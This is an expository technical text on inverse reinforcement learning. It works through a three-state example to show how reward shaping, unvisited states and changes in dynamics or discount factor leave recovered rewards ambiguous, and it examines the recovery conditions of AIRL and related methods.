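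A soft-optimal policy satisfies λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) v(s') − v(s), so only one reward is possible for a given policy and v. To show that this reward works, Cao and colleagues substitute it into the equation for the soft value. The function v solves that equation, but they must also rule out other solutions, so they consider the gap between the true value and v. Where the gap is largest, the equation forces it to be at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. Where the gap is smallest, it must be at least γ times itself, so it cannot be negative. The gap is therefore zero in every state.

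The table gives three members of this family for the expert in the three-state example. The last column uses v(S) = 0, v(A) = −1 and v(B) = 1.

| Step | v = 0 | v = V∗ (true reward) | A third choice of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, action a | −0.15 | 0 | 0.75 |
| S, action b | −1.95 | 0 | −2.85 |
| A, back to S | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| B, back to S | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The third reward penalises being in A and rewards being in B, yet an expert who pursued it would behave exactly like one who pursued the true reward. The expert would still head for A, because the reward of 0.75 for action a and the penalty of 2.85 for action b outweigh the rewards and penalties that follow. No record of the expert's behaviour, however long, would show which of the three columns the expert was pursuing.

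With |S| states and |A| actions in each, a reward on state-action pairs has |S||A| unknowns. The policy gives |S|(|A| − 1) independent observations, since the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves |S| free numbers, which Cao and colleagues identify with the values v(s). For example, a task with 16 states and 4 actions has 64 unknowns and 48 observations, so 16 numbers stay free. The three-state example has four unknown rewards and only one observation, the probability of a in S, which leaves three free numbers, again one per state.

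### The member that a perfect classifier selects

With v = 0 and λ = 1, the formula reduces to log π_E(a|s), which is f at equilibrium, so a perfect discriminator recovers one particular reward from the family. The form of the classifier determines which one, since the demonstrations fit every reward in the family equally well.

Cao and colleagues call an agent with a constant value function myopic, because it values every next state equally and so has no reason to look beyond the current step. They argue that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same word for the reward λ log π, which is the v = 0 case. They study the form of IRL behind GAIL, which searches for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best policy. Restricting this search to myopic rewards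 makes it equivalent to behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood, both for finite data and in the limit.

The logit reveals no more about the reward earlier in training, when it is not yet zero, at least for ideal classifiers. Skalse and colleagues prove that any object computed from another inherits its ambiguity, so two rewards that produce the same policy also produce the same value of everything calculated from that policy. The best logit depends on the expert only through its policy and its occupancy, and the occupancy follows from the policy, the dynamics and the starting states. The true reward therefore affects the logit only through π_E, and all three columns of the table produce identical logits, against every agent and on every step.

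### Constants, scale and unvisited states

Shaping is one of four ways a recovered reward can differ from the true one, and some do more harm than others.

In an endless task with γ < 1, adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to each reward is the same as a potential of −10 everywhere, and it raises every value by 10. The constant is therefore already counted among the |S| free numbers. If the agent can end the run, adding a constant can change the optimal policy, because an extra point per step rewards the agent for prolonging the run. The shaping theorem does not cover that case, since it requires the potential to be zero in the terminal state.

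The scale of the reward depends on the expert's temperature. An expert with rewards of 0, +2 and −2 and a temperature of 2 also chooses action a 86 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 will recover rewards half as large, up to shaping. A new agent trained on them at temperature 1 will act just as the expert would have, so the error matters only if someone compares or combines the recovered reward with another one, such as a hand-written penalty in fixed units. If the temperature is known, the expert's choices determine the scale, because doubling the rewards changes those choices just as halving the temperature does.

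Demonstrations also leave rewards undetermined in states the expert never visits. Shaping adjusts all the rewards through one number per state, whereas each reward in an unvisited state can take any value independently of the rest. A soft-optimal expert takes every available action sooner or later, so with unlimited data only unreachable states remain unobserved. With limited data, rare actions may be missing too. An action with a soft advantage of −14 has a probability of about 0.0000008, so an expert who spent 50,000 steps in the one state where it was available would be expected to take it 0.04 times. The data would then show that the action is bad but hardly how bad. Such gaps can matter a great deal when a new environment leads the agent into states the expert avoided.

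### Experts who never randomise

The limit of |S| free numbers depends on the expert's randomness. For the three-state example, the probabilities in S give the observer one equation:

r(S,a) − r(S,b) + 0.9 [r(A) − r(B)] = 1.8

All three columns of the table satisfy it. If the expert maximises return without an entropy bonus, it always takes a, and the observer learns only that the left-hand side is not negative. A reward of zero everywhere meets that condition. So does another pathological reward that Cao and colleagues describe, which gives any positive amount for the expert's action in each state and zero for the other actions.

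In general, the expert's policy is optimal for a reward if one can write the reward as

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) v(s') − c(s,a)

where v is any function of the state and c is a penalty that is zero for the expert's action and zero or more for the others. A task with 16 states and 4 actions then has 16 free values and 48 free penalties, so the demonstrations restrict the signs of 48 quantities and fix none of them. Skalse and colleagues use the term optimality-preserving transformations for changes that keep the optimal policies, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats them as a class of their own beside potential shaping. Assuming a soft-optimal expert therefore removes most of the ambiguity.

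Skalse and colleagues also consider a Boltzmann-rational expert, which chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the ordinary advantage, computed without entropy bonuses. This expert makes mistakes but values the future as if it would make no more. Its choice frequencies determine the ordinary advantages, because the best action in each state has an advantage of zero, and the reward again has one free number per state. But log π_E equals the ordinary advantage minus a quantity that varies from state to state. Subtracting such a quantity is not in general a form of shaping, so the equilibrium f may not be among the rewards that explain this expert's behaviour.

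### Realised and averaged shaping

The shaping theorem uses the state the agent actually reaches, while Cao and colleagues' formula averages over possible next states. This difference matters when the dynamics are random, but disappears on every possible transition when they are deterministic.

Suppose that action a leads from S to A 80 per cent of the time and to B otherwise, and take γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = −1 and Φ(S) = 0. Realised shaping, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), is +0.9 when the agent arrives in A and −0.9 when it arrives in B. A reward on state-action pairs must give both outcomes the same number, so it can represent only averaged shaping, γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s), which here is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54. The two kinds of shaping give the agent the same expected return and the same policy. But averaged shaping, unlike realised shaping, depends on the transition probabilities of the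 environment where the expert gave the demonstrations.

Skalse and colleagues use S'-redistribution to mean any change in r(s,a,s') that preserves its average over next states for every state and action. Replacing realised shaping with averaged shaping is one such change. They note that redistribution also allows arbitrary rewards on impossible transitions, since these never enter the average. With 16 states and 4 actions, a reward that depends on the next state has 1,024 unknown values, but there are still only 48 observations. Of the 976 remaining degrees of freedom, 960 come from redistribution and 16 from the choice of v.

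The converse of the shaping theorem, as Adamczyk and colleagues state it, is too strong for a single task with random transitions. They say that any addition to the reward that leaves the task's optimal policy unchanged must have the realised form. But a bonus of 1 for arriving in A after action a and a penalty of 4 for arriving in B after it average to 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so they change no decision. No potential produces them. The steps from A and B back to S carry no bonus, so Φ(A) and Φ(B) would have to be equal, and arriving in either state would then earn the same bonus. Cao and colleagues proved the claim for averaged shaping, and they note that potentials on the realised next state don't describe every reward that fits a policy under fixed dynamics.

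### Continuous states

Counting unknowns works only for finite tasks, but a robot's joint angles and speeds take infinitely many values. In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks of fixed length whose rewards may change from step to step. They prove that two rewards give the same soft-optimal distribution over runs exactly when they differ only by averaged shaping whose potential is zero after the last step, and by changes on steps that occur with probability zero. The reward does not affect which steps have probability zero, because every soft-optimal policy gives all actions a positive density.

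They also show that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the loss that IRL minimises is flat along exactly those combinations of weights, if any, that amount to shaping. These flat directions are the same at every setting of the weights. In the three-state example, with one weight for being in A and another for being in B, raising both equally does not change the expert's behaviour, while raising one and lowering the other changes its choice in S. The demonstrations therefore determine the difference between the weights but not their sum.

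Outside the flat directions, the squared error in the weights, measured by the curvature of the loss, is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations do not reduce the error along the flat directions. These results are theoretical, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave for later work the question of how they carry over to practical IRL.

### Experts with a deadline

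An expert who works towards a known deadline can reveal more about the reward, provided that the reward stays the same from step to step. Kim and colleagues proved this in 2021 for deterministic tasks, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random dynamics and to a known final reward. The three-state example shows why. With one step left, a soft-optimal expert in S chooses a and b equally often, so the immediate rewards of the two actions are equal. With more steps left, it chooses a 86 per cent of the time, and this preference must come from a difference of 2 between the rewards in A and B. The change in behaviour makes it possible to separate immediate rewards from later ones, which a single unchanging policy does not allow.

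Two of the four unknowns are still free afterwards. One is a constant added to every reward. The other exists because the agent is in S on every second step, so adding 1 to the rewards in S and subtracting 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 from those in A and B cancels over each round trip. Cao and colleagues show that such strict alternation always prevents identification. If the expert could also wait in S, the alternation would be broken. There would be five rewards to find, and two-step runs would supply four observations, two from each step, leaving only the constant free.

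Both results require the expert to plan for the deadline. They also require the observer to estimate a separate policy for each time step, which takes many runs. A classifier without the time step as input mixes these policies and loses the extra evidence. Comparing the same expert in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, can also remove the ambiguity.

How much of the remaining ambiguity is acceptable depends on what the reward is used for. In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, a source of data is good enough for a purpose if all rewards that fit the data give the same result for that purpose. When the purpose is to train a soft-optimal agent in the expert's own environment, demonstrations are good enough, because every r_v leads back to π_E. The proof uses that environment's transition probabilities T(s'|s,a), and with other probabilities the averaged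 potentials no longer cancel.

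## Why a reward that works in one environment can fail in another

Suppose someone trains a classifier to equilibrium in the three-state example and keeps the resulting f, which is −0.153 for action a in S, −1.953 for action b in S, and 0 in A and B. They then swap the exits, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, and train a new soft-optimal agent on f at temperature 1.

Because f is the same in A and B, the new agent gains nothing by reaching one rather than the other. It takes a with probability 0.858, as the expert did, but a now leads to the bad state. The true reward on the second step averages 0.858 − 0.142 = +0.716 in the original environment. After the swap it averages −0.716, worse than the zero from choosing at random. An agent trained on the true reward would switch to b and keep the average at +0.716.

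Other changes to the environment give the same result. In the proof that f = log π_E gives back the expert's policy, every state has value zero, so the transition probabilities and the discount factor have no effect on the policy. An agent trained on this f at temperature 1 repeats the expert's action probabilities in any environment with the same states and actions. It behaves the same as a behavioural clone but takes much more computation to train.

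### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a reward r' disentangled, with respect to a true reward r and a set of dynamics, if r' and r have the same optimal policy under all dynamics in the set. "Optimal" means soft-optimal, so the two rewards must produce the same action probabilities. This happens exactly when, under each of those dynamics, their soft Q-functions differ only by a function of the state.

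Whether a reward is disentangled depends on the set of dynamics considered. Suppose action a leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise, and action b leads to A with probability q and to B otherwise. Under the true reward, the gap between the Q-values of a and b is 1.8(p − q). Under f, it is always 1.8. The gaps are equal only when p = 1 and q = 0, so within this family f is disentangled only with respect to the original dynamics.

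The definition treats all disagreements alike, although some are much worse than others. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the agent chooses a with probability 0.808 under the true reward and 0.858 under f, so it still favours the better action. If both actions lead to A, the choice doesn't matter, and f only adds a preference for a. The agent favours the worse action only when q is greater than p. Fu and colleagues mention that the definition could allow for some suboptimality, but leave that to later work.

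### Shaping by action and shaping by next state

The failure comes from the way f stores its shaping. At equilibrium f is the true reward shaped by the expert's value function, and a reward on state-action pairs can hold only the average of that shaping over next states. For any potential Φ, such a reward is

r'(s,a) = r(s) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s)

where T is the dynamics of the source environment, in which the expert gave the demonstrations. In a target environment with dynamics T', the same numbers equal the true reward, plus harmless shaping for T', plus a leftover:

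e(s,a) = γ Σ_s' [T(s'|s,a) − T'(s'|s,a)] Φ(s')

The leftover shaping term is a bonus for actions that used to lead to states of high potential and no longer do. With Φ = V∗, the swap gives action a a bonus of 0.9 × (5.99 − 3.99) = 1.8 and action b a penalty of 1.8, which shifts the comparison by 3.6 in favour of a. Under the true reward, b is better by 1.8 in the swapped environment, so the shift leaves a ahead by 1.8.

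The leftover is at most γ times the probability that has moved to other next states, times the difference between the highest and lowest potentials. A small change in the dynamics therefore adds only a limited error to a reward on state-action pairs. For instance, with γ = 0.9 and potentials that differ by 2, the bonus when p falls from 1 to 0.9 is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.18.

The shaped reward r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) uses the realised next state and contains no transition probabilities, so no extra term appears when the dynamics change. By the shaping theorem, this shaping does not change the optimal policy under any dynamics. The table compares the two ways of storing the same shaping, with Φ = V∗.

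| Transition | Environment | Stored by action | Stored by next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, a, to A | original | −0.153 | −0.153 |
| S, b, to B | original | −1.953 | −1.953 |
| S, a, to B | swapped | −0.153 | −1.953 |
| S, b, to A | swapped | −1.953 | −0.153 |

In the swapped environment, an agent trained on the rewards stored by action takes a with probability 0.858. An agent trained on the rewards stored by next state takes b, the correct action, with the same probability.

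The demonstrations contain only the first two transitions, on which the columns agree. In these demonstrations, a always leads to A and b always leads to B. A classifier that receives the state, the action and the next state can attribute any share w of the 1.8 gap to the action and the rest to the next state, and classify equally well. In the swapped environment, the reward for a is then higher than the reward for b by 1.8(2w − 1). With w = 0.75, the agent takes a 71 per cent of the time. With w = 0.5, it is indifferent between the two actions. A linear classifier with one weight for each action and one for each next state would learn w = 0.5 if its training penalised the squares of the weights, but the demonstrations give no reason to prefer that value.

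Random dynamics don't help an unrestricted classifier, even though they would break the link between action and next state. Suppose a led to A only 80 per cent of the time in the source environment, and to B otherwise. The transition probabilities cancel in the best logit, so the ideal f has the same value for both outcomes of a. The shaping it contains therefore depends on the action rather than the next state.

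A convention for choosing among the rewards solves the problem only if it happens to be true. Hao and colleagues study reward transfer after fixing an anchor, which specifies the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. In the three-state example, an anchor of zero everywhere under the uniform policy selects rewards of 0.9 for a, −0.9 for b, and 0 in A and B. These rewards explain the expert perfectly but lead the agent to B after the swap. An anchor of 0 in S, +1 in A and −1 in B would select the true reward, but choosing it requires already knowing those averages.

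### Must a transferable reward depend only on the state?

Fu and colleagues recommend learning rewards that take only the current state as input. As one argument for this, they prove in Theorem 5.2 that if the true reward depends only on the state, then any reward r'(s,a,s') that is disentangled for all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

The proof uses the three-state example with γ = 1 and a potential of 0 in S, 1 in A and −1 in B. Shaping with this potential moves the reward of +1 from the step out of A to action a, and the reward of −1 from the step out of B to action b. The shaped reward has the same optimal policy as the true reward. The proof then swaps where a and b lead. An agent trained on the shaped reward still chooses a, which now takes it through B on every round trip, so its true return goes to negative infinity.

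The example shows that one action-dependent reward fails. According to the theorem, every reward that depends on the action or the next state fails under some dynamics. This claim is much stronger, and the same potential gives a counterexample to it. With γ = 0.9, shaping by the realised next state gives a reward that depends on the next state, with +0.9 for moving from S to A, −0.9 for moving from S to B, and 0 for the steps out of A and B. After the swap, b earns 0.9 and a earns −0.9, so a soft-optimal agent takes b with probability 0.858, as it would under the true reward. By the shaping theorem, the two rewards also give the same soft-optimal policy under all other dynamics.

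For any Φ, the reward r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is disentangled for all dynamics, but it is a function of the state alone only when Φ is constant. Fu and colleagues state the shaping theorem in this form, with the actual next state s', earlier in the same paper, so their Theorem 5.2 contradicts a result they rely on. The proof overlooks this case because it lists the shaped rewards by state and action and omits the next state.

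Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a related example that shaping and scaling do not cover. One reward gives 1 if a particular action in state s1 leads back to s1 and 0.5 if it leads to s2. A second reward swaps these two amounts, and both rewards give 0 for all other transitions. The two rewards rank all policies in the same order under any dynamics, because under both a policy is better the more often it takes that action. But at a fixed temperature, they are not disentangled in the sense of Fu and colleagues. If the action always leads back to s1, the second reward is half the size of the first, and a soft-optimal agent responds to it less strongly.

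The theorem does hold for rewards on state-action pairs when the true reward depends only on the state. To prove this, consider an environment where no action changes the state. Under the true reward r(s), all actions in a state have the same Q-value, so the soft-optimal policy is uniform. Under r'(s,a), the Q-values differ exactly as the rewards do, so the policy is uniform only if r'(s,a) is the same for every action. A reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must give a uniform policy here too, so it cannot depend on the action. The proof needs only this one environment, and it also works for agents without an entropy bonus if all of their optimal policies have to match.

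The corrected theorem still partly supports the advice to make the reward depend only on the current state. A reward that takes the next state as input can transfer to a new environment, but demonstrations from one environment don't lead a classifier to a version that transfers. Removing the action and the next state from the inputs prevents the classifier from learning shaping that depends on the action, but it assumes that the true reward doesn't depend on either input.

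### More inputs, more freedom

Letting the reward depend on the next state can also cause worse failures than the swap. Suppose action a leads to A 80 per cent of the time and to B otherwise. Extra rewards of −100 for arriving in A after a and +400 for arriving in B after a cancel on average, so adding them changes nothing in the source environment. If the probabilities in the target environment are 81 and 19 per cent, the average becomes −5, enough to make the agent avoid a.

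Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any true reward and any two sets of dynamics, we can choose any average reward in the target environment for each state-action pair where the dynamics differ. Some reward will have those averages and still explain the expert as well as the true reward does in the source environment. So without further assumptions, demonstrations don't constrain the average reward of those pairs in the target environment.

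A learned reward can be far from the true reward in a new environment even when the dynamics differ only slightly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Skalse and Abate, measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1. For any difference in the dynamics, however small, the rewards that fit the demonstrations perfectly include pairs whose distance from each other in the target environment is arbitrarily close to 1. The true reward cannot be near both, so at least one of them is about 0.5 or more away from it. This worst-case result contradicts what Skalse and Abate expected in 2022, that the learned and true rewards would presumably rank policies similarly if the two environments were nearly the same.

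The worst case needs extreme rewards, however. In the example above, a shift of one percentage point required a difference of 500 between the rewards for the two outcomes, and a shift of a tenth of a point would require 5,000. A network trained in the ordinary way seems unlikely to produce such differences. As the 2024 paper notes, a reward on state-action pairs cannot produce them, because it does not distinguish between outcomes. Such a reward can still include averaged shaping.

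### Changing the discount factor

Even shaping by the realised next state is safe only if the target environment has the same discount factor as the source. If the shaping used γ and the new agent discounts by γ', then

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ'Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ')Φ(s')

The bracketed term is shaping that does not change the new agent's optimal policy. The last term is a bonus for entering states of high potential if γ' is less than γ, and a penalty if γ' is greater.

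In the three-state example with its original exits, shaping the true reward with potentials of −4 in A, 4 in B and 0 in S gives a reward of −3.6 for moving from S to A and 3.6 for moving from S to B. The step out of A then gives 5 and the step out of B gives −5. At γ = 0.9, the route through A is worth −3.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.9 and the route through B is worth −0.9, before adding the equal value of returning to S. The gap is 1.8, and the agent behaves as the expert does. With the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.5, the two routes are worth −1.1 and 1.1, so the agent goes to the bad state, B, 90 per cent of the time. Under the true reward, it would go there only 27 per cent of the time.

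The preference reverses at a discount factor of 0.72, but the equilibrium f does not change with the discount factor. An agent trained on f still takes action a 86 per cent of the time at 0.5.

Skalse and Abate prove that an IRL model whose results do not change under shaping cannot guarantee transfer to a different discount factor, except in environments where actions do not affect what happens next. They found this surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to work out afterwards which one an expert used. Changing only the distribution of starting states does not harm transfer, provided that the demonstrations determine the expert's policy in every state.

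### Changing the temperature

Shaping leaves soft-optimal policies unchanged at every temperature, so the shaped and true rewards still produce the same policy when the new agent's temperature differs from the expert's. In the original three-state environment at temperature 2, both f and the true reward lead the agent to take a 71 per cent of the time. Temperature does affect the severity of failures that have other causes. After the swap, an agent trained on f enters B 71 per cent of the time at temperature 2, and almost always at a temperature near zero.

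An observer who assumes the wrong temperature for a soft-optimal expert only rescales the recovered reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the rescaled reward still ranks policies correctly in the source environment, and that no other error in the model of the expert has this property. But a soft-optimal agent's probabilities depend on the size of the reward relative to the temperature, so Hao and colleagues measure the target temperature in units of the source temperature.

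In the earlier example, the expert has rewards of 0, +2 and −2 and a temperature of 2, so an observer who assumes a temperature of 1 recovers rewards half as large. At a temperature of 1, an agent should take action *a* 97 per cent of the time with the true rewards, but it takes it 86 per cent of the time with the recovered ones. An engineer using the recovered rewards would have to lower the temperature to 0.5 to correct the difference.

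## Splitting the logit into a reward term and a shaping term

A reward that depends only on the current state has no room for shaping by action, but a classifier cannot work with such a reward alone. In state S it would assign one number to both exits, while the equilibrium f has to be −0.153 for a and −1.953 for b. Gleave and Toyer note that f needs the action or the next state as an input even when the true reward depends on neither, because otherwise f cannot represent the advantage. AIRL gets around this by building f out of two functions of the state:

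f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The term g is the reward term and h is the shaping term. The discriminator's logit is still f − log π(a|s), and logistic regression fits g and h together.

### What each term is meant to absorb

Two actions in the same state share g(s) and h(s), so their values of f can differ only through h(s'), the shaping term at the state each action leads to. In the three-state example, the gap of 1.8 between a and b must come from 0.9 × [h(A) − h(B)], so h(A) must exceed h(B) by 2. The expert's preference for actions that lead to good states is therefore captured by h, leaving g to represent the reward for being in a state, regardless of what comes next.

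The extra terms γh(s') − h(s) are potential-based shaping with the realised next state, so f and g have the same soft-optimal policy for any h and any dynamics. In principle, the agent can train on either. According to econirl's *AIRL*, the documentation page of an open-source package for estimating rewards, the package solves for the policy under g alone by default, but the study reported on that page used the shaped score.

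Rawat and Rust describe the experimenter extracting g after training as the portable reward. A full f of this form would transfer equally well to an endless task with the same discount factor. Dropping h is safer if the target environment has a different discount factor or if runs can end, because shaping does not cancel fully in those cases.

### The theorem and its premises

Fu and colleagues prove in an appendix (Theorem C.1) that g recovers the true reward up to a constant. The proof needs six premises:

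1. The expert is soft-optimal at temperature 1, so log π_E(a|s) = A∗(s,a).
2. Training has reached equilibrium, so f equals log π_E(a|s) on every transition that can occur.
3. The dynamics are deterministic, so s and a determine s'.
4. The true reward r(s) depends only on the current state.
5. The reward term g also takes only the current state as input.
6. The dynamics satisfy the decomposability condition, which concerns the states that share a predecessor.

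Under these premises there is a single number k such that, in every state,

h(s) = V∗(s) + k and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)k

Fu and colleagues write only "const" in both places. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) restates the theorem with each premise stated and gives the relation between the two constants. In an endless task, adding a constant to the reward changes no decision, so this g is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

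The proof also relies on an unlisted premise, that the γ in the discriminator is the expert's own discount factor. If the expert discounts by γ and the discriminator by γ', the same proof gives g(s) = r(s) + (γ/γ' − 1)V∗(s) up to a constant, so some of the value function stays in the reward term. If the expert uses 0.9 and the discriminator 0.99, g contains about −0.09V∗. In the three-state example, where V∗(A) exceeds V∗(B) by 2, that would raise the reward of B relative to A by about 0.18. The error grows with the spread of V∗ across states, which can be large in a long task.

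### The proof

With deterministic dynamics and a state-only reward, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV∗(s') − V∗(s). At equilibrium f equals this advantage, so on every possible transition

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV∗(s') − V∗(s)

One solution is g = r and h = V∗, and the proof has to show that all others differ from it only by the constant. Write Δ(s) = h(s) − V∗(s) for the error in the shaping term. Moving everything that depends on s to the left gives

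g(s) − r(s) − Δ(s) = −γΔ(s')

The left side does not depend on the action. If the agent can go from s to either of two states x and y, the equation holds for both, so Δ(x) = Δ(y). Any two states with a common predecessor therefore have the same error, and so do any two states linked by a chain in which each state shares a predecessor with the next. If such chains connect all the states, Δ is a constant k, and substituting it back gives g(s) − r(s) = k − γk = (1 − γ)k.

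Fu and colleagues use a lemma in their appendix to separate a function of s from a function of s'. They state it for an equation that holds "for all s, s'". Read literally, this would make any condition on the dynamics unnecessary, because if every state could follow every other, both sides would have to be constant. Gleave and Toyer restrict the lemma to transitions that can occur, which makes the decomposability condition necessary.

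The argument does not use the classifier after the second premise. Kang observes that f at equilibrium is the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, which economists have long estimated directly from data. In a small task, one could count the expert's choices, take logarithms and solve the linear equations for g and h without adversarial training. Better training cannot make the solution unique if the equations allow more than one.

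### States with a common predecessor

Two states are linked in one step if some state can lead to either of them in a single move. Links are transitive, so if x is linked to y and y to z, then x is linked to z. The dynamics satisfy the decomposability condition if every state is linked to every other.

Gleave and Toyer warn that the condition can be counterintuitive. It does not concern whether the agent can travel from one state to another. In the three-state example, the condition fails even though the agent can get from any state to any other within two moves. A and B are linked because S leads to both. S shares no predecessor with either, because only A and B lead to S and they lead nowhere else. The states fall into two linked groups, {A, B} and {S}, because the agent alternates between S and the other two.

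Alternation was also the problem for the expert with a deadline, whose behaviour left the same two numbers undetermined. Fu and colleagues use this environment to argue that a transferable reward must depend only on the state, although their recovery theorem doesn't apply to it.

### A wrong reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly

In the example, the equation for f gives four conditions, one for each possible transition. The six unknowns are the values of g and h in the three states. We can therefore choose two of them freely, one in each linked group. The next table shows three of the solutions.

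| Solution | g(S) | g(A) | g(B) | h(S) | h(A) | h(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward and V∗ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 5.54 | 5.99 | 3.99 |
| Error of 1 in h(A) and h(B) | −0.9 | 2 | 0 | 5.54 | 6.99 | 4.99 |
| Smallest sum of squares | −0.75 | 0.72 | −1.28 | 0.25 | 0.94 | −1.06 |

All three give f = −0.153 for action a, −1.953 for action b, and 0 for the moves back to S. No classifier of this form can distinguish between the three, however many demonstrations it is trained on.

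The reward (−0.9, 2, 0) differs from the true reward by −0.9 in S and +1 in both A and B. After discounting, these differences cancel on every round trip.

To suppress drift along directions that do not affect behaviour, econirl adds a small penalty on the squares of g and h. In this example, a slight penalty on the six numbers would select the row with the smallest sum of squares as the unique solution. That solution is incorrect because it gives S a reward 0.47 below the midpoint between A and B, whereas the true reward of S is exactly at the midpoint.

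### What the wrong reward costs in a new environment

Suppose that in the target environment the exit to A is closed, and the agent in S may either stay there or visit B and come back. We ignore the entropy bonus for now. Under the true reward, staying in S forever is worth 0. Visiting B on every second step is worth

−0.9 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ −4.7

so the agent should stay. With g = (−0.9, 2, 0), staying costs 0.9 on every step, which comes to −0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −9. Visiting B costs 0.9 on every second step and nothing in between, which comes to about −4.7. An agent trained on this g therefore keeps going back to the worst state in the task.

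With the entropy bonus at temperature 1, the difference is smaller but in the same direction. From S, a soft-optimal agent goes to B 24 per cent of the time under the true reward and 53 per cent under the wrong g.

The wrong g works in some environments. After the swap of exits, which ruined the reward stored by action, an agent trained on (−0.9, 2, 0) correctly takes b with probability 0.858. The agent still alternates between S and {A, B}, so the errors cancel. Such an error is harmless if every move in the target environment leads to the same linked group as the moves from that state did in the source. Staying in S breaks this rule, since every move from S used to lead to {A, B}. The decomposability condition is therefore sufficient for transfer to all dynamics, but it may not be necessary for a particular target.

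### Adding a stay action to the demonstrations

If the expert could also have stayed in S during the demonstrations, then S, A and B would all have been possible successors of S, which would link all three states. The extra transition would add a fifth equation for the same six unknowns, leaving only the constant k free.

The new evidence rules out the wrong reward, g = (−0.9, 2, 0). With the true reward (0, 1, −1) and three choices in S, a soft-optimal expert stays 43 per cent of the time, takes a 49 per cent of the time and takes b 8 per cent of the time. For the wrong g to match the other four transitions, h(S) has to be about 8.48. The value of f for staying is then −0.9 + 0.9 × 8.48 − 8.48 ≈ −1.75, but it should be log 0.43 ≈ −0.85. A classifier with that g would give staying a probability of only 17 per cent, and training would correct it.

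Fu and colleagues suggest adding such a self-transition to every state of a task in which the agent keeps returning to all states. Here one is enough, but the expert has to use it at least occasionally for the data to contain the fifth equation.

### How often the condition holds

Grid worlds, a standard test bed in which an agent moves between the cells of a grid, often fail this condition. Gleave and Toyer colour the cells like a checkerboard. If every action moves the agent to an adjacent cell, white cells lead only to black ones and black cells only to white ones, so no white cell is linked to a black one. With γ = 0.9, a recovered reward could then contain a spurious +1.9 on every white cell and −1.9 on every black cell. The discounted sum of these amounts is +1 along any path from a white cell and −1 along any path from a black cell, so they don't affect the agent's choices. But if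 the target environment let the agent stand still, the agent would have a strong incentive to stop on a white cell. Including a "stay" action in the demonstrations fixes this too.

Kang lists other cases that fail. Deterministic systems with little branching often do, since a state with only one exit creates no links. A state that the agent never enters, such as a starting position it cannot return to, has no predecessor. The data then don't determine h at that state, and g can rise or fall with it. This is harmless unless a target environment lets the agent return there.

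Fu and colleagues remark, without proof, that the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks for these methods, such as MuJoCo (a physics simulator for robot bodies) and Atari games, satisfy it.

A simple example gives some reason for doubt. A point mass moves on a line, with position x and velocity v. At each step the agent's push a changes the velocity to v' = v + a, and the mass then moves to x' = x + v'. Every state that can follow (x, v) therefore satisfies x' − v' = x. Two states with a common predecessor must have the same previous position, so no chain of links can join states whose previous positions differ. The condition fails, even though the agent can steer the mass anywhere. With γ = 0.9, the reward term could contain an extra v − 0.1x, which looks like a bonus for moving to the right, and the model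 would fit the demonstrations equally well.

This error would remain harmless if the strength of the agent's push changed, because the position would still change by the velocity. It would mislead the agent if the mass were also carried by a current that was stronger in some places than in others. Contacts, joint limits and nonlinear forces can create links that this system lacks, so the calculation does not settle whether the condition holds for a simulated ant. But it does show that the condition needs checking, because an agent's ability to reach every state does not guarantee it.

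*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tries to replace the condition with a simpler one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) average the transition probabilities over the expert's choices to get a state-to-state transition matrix P. They require P − I, where I is the identity matrix, to have rank |S| − 1, the highest possible. They admit that nobody can test this when the dynamics are unknown, but consider it very feasible in practice. The requirement is easy to satisfy, since it holds in any finite task where the expert keeps returning to every state.

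It is also too weak. The three-state example has rank 2, the highest possible for three states, but (−0.9, 2, 0) fits its demonstrations perfectly. The proof fails in two places. First, it averages the equation for the reward error over actions, although the equation has to hold for each action separately. Averaging discards the comparisons that link the states. Second, Zhang and colleagues solve the averaged equation with the reward error set to zero, although the proof is supposed to establish that this error is constant.

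They also offer an example meant to show that the original condition is too weak. A middle state leads to itself and to two other states with probability one third each, and those two states lead only to themselves. If these probabilities come from the expert choosing among three deterministic actions, the middle state links all three states and the proof above holds. The example counts against the condition only if the transitions themselves are random, which the assumption of deterministic dynamics rules out.

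*f-IRL* (2020) relies on the same original condition as AIRL. It learns a reward by matching how often the expert visits each state, and claims to recover the reward up to a constant when the condition holds. Any doubt about whether a benchmark satisfies the condition therefore applies to this guarantee too.

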